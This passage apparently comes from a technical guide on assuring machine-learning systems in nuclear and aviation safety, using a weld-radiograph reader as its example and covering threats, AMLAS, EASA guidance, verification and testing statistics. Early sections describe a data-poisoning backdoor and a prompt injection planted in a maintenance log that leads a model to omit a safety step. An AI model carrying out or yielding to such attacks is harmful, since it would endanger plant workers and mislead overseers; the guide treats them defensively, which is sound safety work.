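| Poisoned training data | Models trained on the same data learn the same false rule | Records of where data came from, control over who can change labels, separate data for the second layer |
| Tampered update | One update replaces the model, its threshold and the monitor's limits | Digital signatures, tests before installation, a separate update process for the monitor |
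| Access to the plant network | An intruder changes an image or reading before any layer receives it | Divided networks, restricted access, a separate sensor or original record for comparison |

Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in the training data. An attacker might add crack images that are labelled "acceptable" and have a small mark in one corner. The trained model would perform normally on ordinary test films but pass any crack whose film has the mark. Pre-trained models carry a similar risk because, as Adelard notes, buyers often cannot trace the models' code or training data. If the weld reader's two models started from the same pre-trained network, both could contain the same hidden flaw.

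An intruder on the network may not need to alter the models. If the intruder replaces the scan of a cracked weld with a scan of a sound one, both models and the radiographer who checks the screen will get an image of a sound weld. Comparing a sample of scans with the physical films would reveal the switch, as long as the intruder cannot choose the sample.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. A false note in a maintenance log could cause a model to omit a safety step from a work instruction. Asking a second language model to check the result may not help if that model reads the same log.

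Ordinary security measures such as access control, encryption and audit records still apply. CISA also advises operators to obtain a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and to ask whether the product can run on site without a permanent internet connection. A digital signature shows that an update came from the vendor and that nobody changed it on the way, but it doesn't protect the operator if an attacker has already broken into the vendor's systems, so the operator has to test signed updates too. ONR treats the security of AI suppliers as a continuing obligation for the same reason.

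The strongest protection is a layer that an attacker cannot reach through the network. A mechanical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far works whatever the software commands. A pressure switch wired directly to a shut-off valve offers similar protection, although someone on site could tamper with it.

### When the monitor makes the AI useless

A monitor can make almost any AI system safe by rejecting nearly all of the system's outputs. Designers need a region of operation where the system is safe and the AI also works well, and that region must be large enough to justify the system's cost.

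Stricter input checks on the weld reader leave more films for the radiographer to read. A radiographer who takes five minutes per film needs about 833 hours to read 10,000 films. If the checks reject only films that show welds too thick for the model, and these are a fifth of the total, the radiographer spends 167 hours on them. Suppose the company tightens the checks to accept only films that closely resemble its test images, and they reject 70%. The radiographer then needs 583 hours, and the company still has to pay for the models, the monitors and the evidence that they work.

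An overcautious monitor can also create risk in a running plant. Each unnecessary shutdown stresses equipment and requires the protection systems to act, and Adelard warns that extra shutdowns may cancel the benefit of the AI. Operators who lose hours of production to false alarms may also be tempted to disable the monitor. Pilots would likewise have turned off the F-16's system if it had interfered with normal low flying, so its designers made it wait until the last moment when it could still prevent a crash.

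A dutyholder needs evidence from service to justify wider limits. Herd and colleagues describe how to collect this evidence while a safety envelope prevents the AI's mistakes from doing harm, and how to update the estimated failure rate separately for each situation. The owner of a weld reader might then relax the checks for thin pipes, for which it has hundreds of results, and keep them strict for thick ones. This works only if someone finds out whether each output was correct, which for a cleared weld means inspecting it again.

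The trade-off is hardest when the AI's whole benefit comes from using up a safety margin. Participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project considered using AI to justify operating a plant closer to its limits. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, they stressed the need for diverse and redundant barriers, and suggested that fixed rules or a physics model could corroborate the AI's output. The plant cannot use the extra margin if the physics model is too cautious to confirm the AI's answer, and it does not need the AI if the model is accurate and fast enough to find the answer itself. Using both is worthwhile when the physics model can check a proposed answer reliably but would take too long to search for one.

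## Collecting data and training the model

A monitor cannot find a crack that the weld reader missed on a good film, so the dutyholder also needs evidence that the model rarely misses such cracks. Most of this evidence comes from records of how the developers chose the images, trained the model and tested it. Developers must keep these records as they work, because a year later they are unlikely to remember which films they left out or why.

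### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York created Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for organising this work. ONR and its partners studied AMLAS during the sandbox. The table follows the account in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) and includes questions an assessor might ask about the weld reader.

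| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the model's role | Safety requirements for the model | Do they cover every hazard the model could contribute to? |
| 2. Model requirements | The safety requirements from stage 1 | Measurable targets for performance and robustness, and a check that they are the right ones | Could a model meet the targets and still be unsafe? |
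| 3. Data | The targets | Data requirements with reasons, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, and results of checking them | How do these films differ from the site's own? |
| 4. Training | The targets, development data and internal test data | A chosen model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Why did the developers choose this model over the others they trained? |
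| 5. Verification | The chosen model, the targets and separate verification data | Test results, any formal proofs, and a justification of the data | Had anyone who trained the model seen these films? |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model and details of the equipment it will run on | A list of assumptions and results of tests on that equipment | Does the model give the same verdicts on the site's computers? |

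Each stage also adds to the written argument that the model is safe enough for its role. Developers often have to return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that has to recognise stop signs. In stage 1, they require the model to detect a sign in 95% of video frames once the sign is within 80 metres, to report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At 30 frames a second, the 1% limit still allows a false sign about every three seconds. The car therefore needs software that brakes only after the model has detected a sign in several frames, and the assessor has to examine that software too.

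In stage 2, Paterson and colleagues replace the three requirements from stage 1 with a minimum of 0.90 on a single score, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed ones. A model that missed 8% of signs and made no other mistakes would score about 0.92 and pass, although stage 1 allowed it to miss only 5%. They do say that developers must show that the score guarantees all three requirements, but in this example it would not guarantee the limit on missed signs.

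The three data sets in stage 3 have different uses. Developers train models on the development data and compare candidates on the internal test data. Each time they adjust the training after a test, their choices suit those test images a little better. A separate team therefore holds back the verification data until the developers consider the model finished. This team looks for difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog. For the weld reader, the team also has to divide the collection by weld, not by film, because two overlapping films can show the same crack. If one film is in the training data and the other is in the test, the model may be able to pass by memorizing the crack.

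Some hazards appear only in stage 6. When AMLAS was applied to one system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, users found that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The weld reader could make a similar mistake by marking only half the length of a crack, which might lead the grading model to accept it.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* links to three cases in which developers applied the method to a wildfire alert system, emergency braking for pedestrians and advice on treating sepsis. These cases show that people can follow AMLAS, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it, and their open questions include how to choose precise targets and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning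 that ends before deployment, so it suits the static weld reader.

### Four properties of the data

Because the training images act as the model's specification, developers using AMLAS set requirements for their relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy.

Data is relevant if it resembles what the model will receive in service. In the road-sign example, the images came from Germany but the car would drive in Britain, so the developers had to remove signs not used there. For the weld reader, the team can compare the steel, wall thickness, film type and scanner recorded for each training image with those on site. The team can also train a simple classifier to tell training films from site films. If the classifier succeeds easily, the two collections differ in some way that the team needs to identify.

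Data is complete if it covers every condition in the operating domain for every class of object. Paterson and colleagues list six features of the road scene, such as rain and glare, with three or four settings each. These give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, before counting the signs. To test the weld data, the team can make a grid of conditions for each type of defect and count the films in each cell. Three bands of thickness, four levels of contrast and two welding methods make 24 cells, so a collection with 15 cracks would leave at least nine cells empty in the grid for cracks.

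Balance means having enough examples of each class, including rare and dangerous ones. To test for it, an assessor should count the separate defects of each type, treating ten films of one crack as one defect, and then check the model's detection rate for each type. The assessor should also ask whether the developers merged any classes. In the road-sign example, the developers there combined rare warnings about different animals into one class, which balanced the data. Merging cracks with lack of fusion would also make the weld data look balanced, but it would hide the shortage of cracks.

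Accurate data mostly means accurate labels. Suppose radiographers labelled 10,000 old films, missed the crack in 5 of the 15 films that showed one, and labelled the rest correctly. The labels are 99.95% correct, yet the model is trained to classify a third of the films with cracks as sound metal. To find such mistakes, a second radiographer can relabel a sample of the films without seeing the original labels, but may miss the same faint cracks. The team therefore also needs to check some of the welds by ultrasound or by cutting them open.

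Improving one property of the data can harm another. For the sludge model, ONR expects the developers to build a test rig and film drops of materials whose runniness they already know. The labels would be very accurate, but the films might be less relevant if real radioactive sludge looks or flows differently.

### The weld training set

Nuclear welders work to high standards, so real defects are scarce. ONR advises dutyholders to decide at the start whether they can make up the shortage with data from other applications or with synthetic images.

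Developers can make synthetic images by copying a crack from a real film onto films of sound welds, calculating how X-rays would pass through an imaginary crack, or training another neural network to generate pictures of cracks. Copied cracks are realistic, but if developers paste 20 cracks onto 1,000 films, the model still learns from only 20 cracks, and the model may learn to recognise the faint edge of the pasted patch. Calculated cracks can have any shape, but they may be straighter or sharper than real ones. A generating network trained on 20 cracks has little information about what other cracks look like.

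The team can also make real welds with deliberate defects. This costs more, and a deliberate crack may differ from an accidental one, but the film is real and the team knows exactly which defects the metal contains.

The best way to check synthetic images is to keep images of real defects out of training and use them for verification. If the model finds 95% of synthetic cracks but only 70% of real cracks of similar size, the synthetic ones are too easy. Verification on synthetic cracks alone would not reveal this gap. The developers will want to train on the few real cracks they have, but nothing can replace those cracks in verification.

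The training and tests that ONR describes lack normal films, which is a more basic problem because one of the two models has to separate cleared films from those with defects. A model that called every film defective would find 100% of the defects in such a test, so a high detection rate is not yet evidence that the model can tell the two apart.

The effect on sound welds depends on how the developers built the model. If it chooses among types of defect and has no option for "none", it will assign every sound weld to one of them. If it marks areas within the image, it has had some training in ignoring the clean metal around each defect, but only on films that showed a defect. Nobody knows how it would respond to scratches, surface ripples or lettering on a film that shows no defect.

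The companies can fix this by adding films of sound welds, which are easy to obtain, but the training data needs films of both sound and defective welds from each source. Suppose the films of defective welds came from a laboratory and the company added films of sound welds from the construction site. The model could score well by learning to recognise the laboratory's scanner, and would then pass cracked welds scanned on site.

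### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Aviation regulators needed a replacement for tracing each line of code to a requirement. Aviation Today (2021) reported that in 2021 EASA proposed "learning assurance", which focuses instead on whether the data is correct and representative, how the developers trained the model, and whether the model will work on new data.

Conventional aviation projects follow a V-shaped process. Engineers work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other side, testing each level against its requirements. EASA adds another V for machine learning, making a W. In the first V, developers define requirements for the data, prepare it, plan the training, train the model and verify the result. In the second V, engineers turn the trained model into software for the aircraft's computer and verify it there. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*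 (2025) notes that the industry's forthcoming standard, ED-324, reuses much of the existing guidance on software and hardware, including DO-178C.

The second V is necessary because a model can change when engineers transfer it to another computer. For example, they may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. If a cracked weld scored 0.503 on the developers' computer but scores 0.498 on the site's, the model will now miss the crack at a threshold of 0.5. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a definition of what must stay the same in this transfer. Engineers should compare the two versions film by film, because the average can stay the same even if the transferred model misses a crack that the original found and finds another that the original missed.

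According to the same paper, EASA's 2024 guidance and the draft of ED-324, neither of which is binding, cover only supervised models trained before deployment, in systems whose failure would be no worse than "major". They therefore offer no route to approval for a model that could cause a catastrophic failure by itself.

EASA's June 2026 draft (proposed Issue 03) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which software reasons from explicit facts and rules. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on the draft's opening chapters, explains that learning assurance now covers training scenarios as well as data, and that a parallel form of assurance covers knowledge bases.

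A reinforcement learning system has no labelled examples, so an assessor has to examine the simulator, the reward and the situations in which the system was trained. If a simulator leaves out the delay in a pressure sensor, a controller may learn to run a reactor closer to its limit than is safe with the real sensor. For symbolic AI, the assessor can read each rule but also needs to look for missing or conflicting rules, and for rules that together produce conclusions nobody foresaw.

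AMLAS and EASA's process cover much of the same work but differ in who decides what evidence is enough. Under AMLAS, the developers decide and have to defend their choice in a written argument. EASA lists objectives that vary with how serious a failure would be. It also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data, whereas AMLAS relies on independent tests and, where feasible, formal proof. A British nuclear licensee could use AMLAS to build its argument and EASA's objectives to check it for omissions. The use cases in EASA's 2024 guidance include finding damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts, although EASA has only partly applied its objectives to these use cases.

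### Generalisation and robustness

A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data as on its training data. It is robust if small or foreseeable changes to an input do not make its output wrong. EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) studied practical methods and tools for assessing both properties, and for judging whether data is complete and representative. In a September 2026 summary, EASA calls these topics central to making AI assurance feasible, but does not claim that MLEAP found a general solution.

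Learning theory provides limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In a simple version, with 95% confidence, the error rate on new images exceeds the rate on the training images by at most √((ln *N* + ln 20) / (2*n*)), where *n* is the number of training images and *N* is the number of different models that training could have produced. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible versions, so ln *N* is about 22 million. With 10,000 images, the limit is about 3,300 percentage points, which is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Bringing the limit down to 5 points would take about 4.4 billion images.

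Researchers have found tighter formulas, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that EASA acknowledges such limits are usually too loose for large networks. The proposed Issue 03 therefore splits the objective into a limit that developers derive in advance and a check on the finished model. A finished model is easier to assess because *N* is 1. With 10,000 test images not used in training, the same formula gives a margin of 1.2 points. This figure holds only if the films in service resemble those in the test.

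To test robustness, developers can degrade the images in steps. Paterson and colleagues describe adding fog to road scenes until the model no longer meets its target, then comparing that level with the worst fog the car is expected to encounter. The weld team could gradually reduce the contrast of its films and compare the contrast at which the model misses its target with the lowest the operating domain allows. ONR's earlier sandbox pilot concluded that data with a different level of noise can worsen a model's output, but that natural variation in the training data may make the system more robust.

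The results also depend on how the team describes the operating domain. In a collision-avoidance example, MLEAP described it by the ranges of the network's inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Other researchers have included the weather and the pilot's reaction time. MLEAP's description is easier to test thoroughly, but it does not cover a pilot who reacts too slowly to correct advice.

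### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a defined range, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. Researchers developed much of the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. Even after they shrank the table for horizontal manoeuvres by a factor of about 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table.

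Christensen and colleagues report that other researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One such property might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. Each unit in such a network either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. Once the program sets which units pass numbers on, the network becomes a set of linear equations that the program can check exactly. A network with 300 units has 2^300, or about 10^90, possible combinations. Reluplex can rule out many of them together, but the computation still grows exponentially with the size of the network. A 2023 comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

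Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem with a "safety net". They compared their networks with the table at every point on a grid of possible situations, with about 2.2 million points for a simplified horizontal system and 36 million for a vertical one. The networks gave the right advice at 99.65% of the points for the horizontal system and 97.77% for the vertical one. The researchers stored the correct advice for the remaining points in a small table, which the system checks before it uses a network. The combined systems take up about 5 and 223 megabytes, respectively, and agree with the original table at every grid point.

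That guarantee has limits. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, and the 41 bearings in the horizontal grid are about 9 degrees apart. The full ACAS X standards cover far more situations, so a real safety net would be much larger. The proof also shows only that the system reproduces the table, so the safety net will reproduce any bad advice the table contains.

The weld reader has no such table, because nobody can list every possible film with its correct verdict. Nobody can define a crack in terms of pixels either, so developers cannot state "the model finds every crack" as a property to prove. They can prove local robustness, which means that no pixel change below a set size alters the verdict on a particular film. Paterson and colleagues note that even this proof takes too much computation for many of the networks that industry uses.

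A locally robust verdict can still be wrong. If the model clears a film that shows a crack, it may provably clear every slightly different version too. Robustness can even be a fault. Suppose developers prove that, for a film that shows no defects, changing any pixels by up to five grey levels never changes the verdict from "cleared". If a tight crack would darken that film by only four levels, they have proved that the model will miss it.

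### Explanations as evidence

Explanation methods are meant to show what a model's answer depends on. A common one produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the result. EASA treats explanations for engineers and investigators separately from those for people using the system, who need less detailed explanations and need them sooner.

Explanations are most useful for finding faults in the model. If the heat map for a cracked weld highlights the lettering at the edge of the film, the model may have learned that films with certain serial numbers contain defects. The developers can test this by covering the lettering. If the prediction changes, they have found a problem in the training data that they would have missed by relying on a good test score.

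More recent methods examine the model's internal calculations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Schlichting and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate runways in images and broke its internal representation into simpler components that people can interpret. The network's predictions relied largely on the components with meaningful content. The researchers also propose monitoring the representation in service, along with the operating conditions and outputs. The study covers one model, and they call the technical means of providing such evidence for neural networks an open problem.

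A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a model is accurate. A heat map can highlight the right part of the weld even when the model grades the defect wrongly. If the model misses a crack and clears the film, the map may highlight nothing, leaving the radiographer without a warning. The map may also misrepresent how the model reached its verdict. An assessor can check this by having the developers replace the highlighted area with clean metal, which should change the verdict if the map is correct. Even if the map passes this check on a hundred films, the assessor still needs test results to know how many cracks the model misses.

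## Working out how much testing is enough

To find out how many cracks a model misses, an assessor has to test it on films of welds with known defects. A poor model can do well on a small test by luck. For example, a model that finds only 80% of defects has about an 11% chance of finding all ten in a test with ten defects. The assessor therefore needs to include enough defects to make such a result unlikely.

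### The rule for tests without failure

Suppose a system fails each test with probability *p* and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with confidence *C* that the failure probability is below *p*, the assessor chooses *n* so that a system exactly at the limit would pass every test with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*:

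(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*, or *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For the industry's weld target of 90% detection with 95% confidence, *p* is 0.1 and *C* is 0.95. A system that finds exactly 90% of defects has a 5.2% chance of finding 28 out of 28 and a 4.7% chance of finding 29 out of 29, so a test on 29 defects is enough if the system finds them all.

If the test plan allows one miss, the assessor adds the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none. For *n* defects, the sum is 0.9^*n* + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9^(*n* − 1), which first drops below 5% at 46 defects.

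| Misses allowed | Defects needed to show 90% detection | Chance that a system finding 95% passes that test | Defects needed to show 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 124 |

Small tests protect the buyer from a bad system but often reject a good one. With 200 defects and up to 12 misses allowed, a system that finds 95% of defects would pass about 80% of the time. A supplier with a good product therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test.

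The assessor has to choose the plan before the test starts. If a team plans for 29 defects but extends the test to 46 after seeing one miss, a system that finds exactly 90% of defects gets a second way to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 4.7% to 7.2%.

Meeting a target for the average also shows little about how well the model detects cracks. The earlier hazard analysis led to a requirement to find 95% of cracks and unfused areas. To demonstrate this, the model would have to be tested on 59 such defects without missing any. The example project had only 40, of which 15 were cracks. Even if the model found all 15 cracks, the result would support a detection rate of only 82%, so the dutyholder would have to collect cracked welds from other projects or make them.

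### Why very rare failures are beyond testing

At 95% confidence and for small *p*, the rule simplifies to about 3/*p* tests. The table applies it to the least demanding claim in each safety integrity level (SIL).

| Claim: fails less often than | Faultless tests needed | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (SIL 1) | 29 | Half an hour |
| 1 in 100 (SIL 2) | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 (SIL 3) | 2,995 | 2 days |
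| 1 in 10,000 (SIL 4) | 29,956 | 3 weeks |

Testing in three weeks is feasible for a shutdown function if a computer can generate realistic demands and check each response, but not for a weld reader, because nobody has 30,000 real welds with known cracks.

Showing through testing that a system meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without failure, or 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. In the early 1990s, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that such testing is impractical. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see a failure.

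Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other approach is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second and takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, the chance of failure could be as high as 1% per hour. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence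 would predict.

The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with the weld reader. If the model and an ultrasonic inspection each miss 10% of defects, a dutyholder might hope that only 1% get past both. To show this without assuming that their misses are independent, the dutyholder would have to try both methods on 299 defects and find none that both missed.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by considering how well a run without failure predicts future reliability. For an observer with no other evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. That observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of testing without failure to give the program an even chance of running for another billion.

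Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could make up for what testing cannot show. Suppose a company has used the same development method on ten projects and all ten met their reliability targets. If nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next project will succeed is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%, which leaves too much doubt for a claim of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining such a record with tests supports a stronger claim, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

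They do not think the aviation target is excessive. They estimate that a system meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in 30 years. But nobody can demonstrate in advance that a system meets the target.

Computers are now much faster, and Butler and Finelli had already noted an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. A program that acts once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap simulation had made long tests easier. The main doubts then concern the simulator and the method used to check each answer. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them, because what a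 test can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

The chance that a safety analysis is wrong can matter more than the failure rate it calculates. Suppose an analysis gives a rate of one failure per billion hours, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is wrong and the true rate is one per 100,000 hours. That possibility alone contributes one failure per 100 million hours, ten times the calculated rate. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

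### What makes the numbers valid

The sample-size rule depends on several conditions, and a test of 29 defects can easily break all of them.

The samples must be independent. Suppose a test uses 30 defects from six faulty welding runs, five from each, and the model's results within a run have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides 30 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, so the test is equivalent to only ten independent defects. Finding all 30 would support a detection rate of 74%, not 90%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the chance that one failure follows another as a second unknown, so assessors can state how confident they are that the tests are correlated.

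The test must also match real operating conditions. In the earlier invented example, the system found 97.5% of pores, 53% of cracks and 90% of all defects. This system would pass a test on 29 defects drawn at random from the project about 5% of the time. It would pass 48% of the time if the supplier chose only pores, and almost never if the supplier chose only cracks. The assessor should draw the test defects at random from the kinds that will occur at the plant, or set a separate target for each kind.

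The 29 successes are evidence only about the system that was tested, so they no longer count if the vendor later retrains the model or if the decision threshold or scanner changes.

Finally, the developers must not have used the test set before. Suppose a supplier has 20 versions of its model, each with a true detection rate of exactly 90%, and tests each one on a fresh set of 29 defects. The chance that at least one version passes by finding all 29 is about 62%. If the supplier reports only that version, the buyer sees a perfect score and can't know about the other 19 versions. Reusing one set of films is no better, because the developers gradually fit the model to those films.

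Operating records can supplement testing, but only if they are detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car's plan. Their example log contains 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were dangerous. They show that an assessor who tries to make cautious allowances for the missing detail can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

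It can also be hard to tell whether a decision was correct. If the car brakes, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. For the weld reader, cleared welds are the hard ones to judge, because a missed crack appears in the log as a success.

### Using evidence from before the test

The rule so far assumes the assessor knows nothing about the system before the test. Bayesian statistics instead starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the test results. This gives the probability that the system meets its target. The 95% in the earlier rule means instead that a system just short of the target would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

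An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior, and conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* in which the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε, along with a lower limit that no real system's failure probability could fall below. Many priors fit those statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

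If the test has no failures, that worst case puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. The final confidence is then

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Suppose the developers of the weld reader aimed for it to find 98% of defects, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that it finds at least 90%. If earlier evidence makes the assessor 90% confident that the developers met their goal, it is enough for the reader to find all of nine test defects. At 50% prior confidence, it must find 35 without a miss, and at 10%, 61. An assessor with a weak prior therefore needs more test defects than the 29 required by the ordinary rule.

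How much the earlier evidence reduces testing depends on its quality. A 90% prior means that about nine in ten comparable systems with similar evidence would have met the goal, but nobody has such a record for weld-reading models. A prior is easier to justify for a system with a simple conventional safety layer, because engineers can verify that layer by established methods. The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice, for example by using the same films to form the prior and to run the test.

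This method cannot support a failure rate below the original goal, however many tests succeed, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in one. If failures occur during testing, the method can also require far more testing than classical statistics. Zhao and colleagues calculated that supporting one claim about driverless cars, with 43 deaths during testing, would take 79 billion miles with this method, compared with 5 billion under classical statistics. The method is conservative only for the measure the assessor chose, because the worst-case prior for one measure, such as confidence in a limit, can give an optimistic answer for another, such as the expected failure rate.

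### Driverless cars: the estimate and the record

In 2016 the research organisation RAND estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. To show that it was 20% better, allowing for some deaths, it would need about 5 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues found that an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than people would need only 69 million miles without a death, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

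The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly RAND's lower figure. RAND's figure applies only if nobody has died, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles, so Waymo's mileage alone does not settle RAND's question. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result about them.

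Waymo has results for more frequent events, such as injury crashes. The human drivers in its comparison have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, roughly 350 times the national rate of deaths, so evidence about injuries builds up much faster than evidence about deaths.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
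| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |

The counts in the table are derived from Waymo's rounded differences and percentages. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates with an exact method for counts of rare events. By that method, three serious crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. If the human figure is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, it is about 79% to 85%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either result, but the intervals do not account for errors in the comparison itself.

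The comparison group is all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding motorways. Waymo weights the human crash rates towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would fall to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

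This group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the result does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it lacks mileage data for such drivers. An insurance study that it cites found 92% fewer injury claims for its cars than for human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than for recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment. The human benchmark is also not adjusted for time of day. Analysts further object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

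Waymo also did better than human drivers in an outside study, though by a smaller margin. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. Results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they relied on mileage that Waymo provided voluntarily. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

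*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files federal reports. The mix can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers, but it can help explain a known reduction. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections is 96% below the human rate, while its rate of rear-end injury crashes is only 48% below, so rear-end crashes make up a larger share of those that remain.

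The objection closest to the weld reader's problem is that Waymo combines results from many software releases. Splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a new version can need. Suppose an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to approve each release and uses the crash record to check that process afterwards.

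RAND was right that a company could not drive enough miles before launch to prove a low death rate. Waymo gathered its evidence by carrying passengers before it had that proof, and most of the evidence concerns injuries rather than deaths. A nuclear plant cannot learn about pipe ruptures this way. It can collect results through shadow running before anyone relies on the model. It can also study frequent errors, such as missed pores, but a low rate of missed pores does not establish a low rate of missed cracks.

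### Can anyone quantify an AI component's failure probability?

ONR's sandbox report describes a weld target that sets a limit on the probability that an AI component will fail, and 29 detections out of 29 would meet it. The joint principles of the three nuclear regulators appear to rule out this approach. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) states that nobody yet has a way to quantify that probability.

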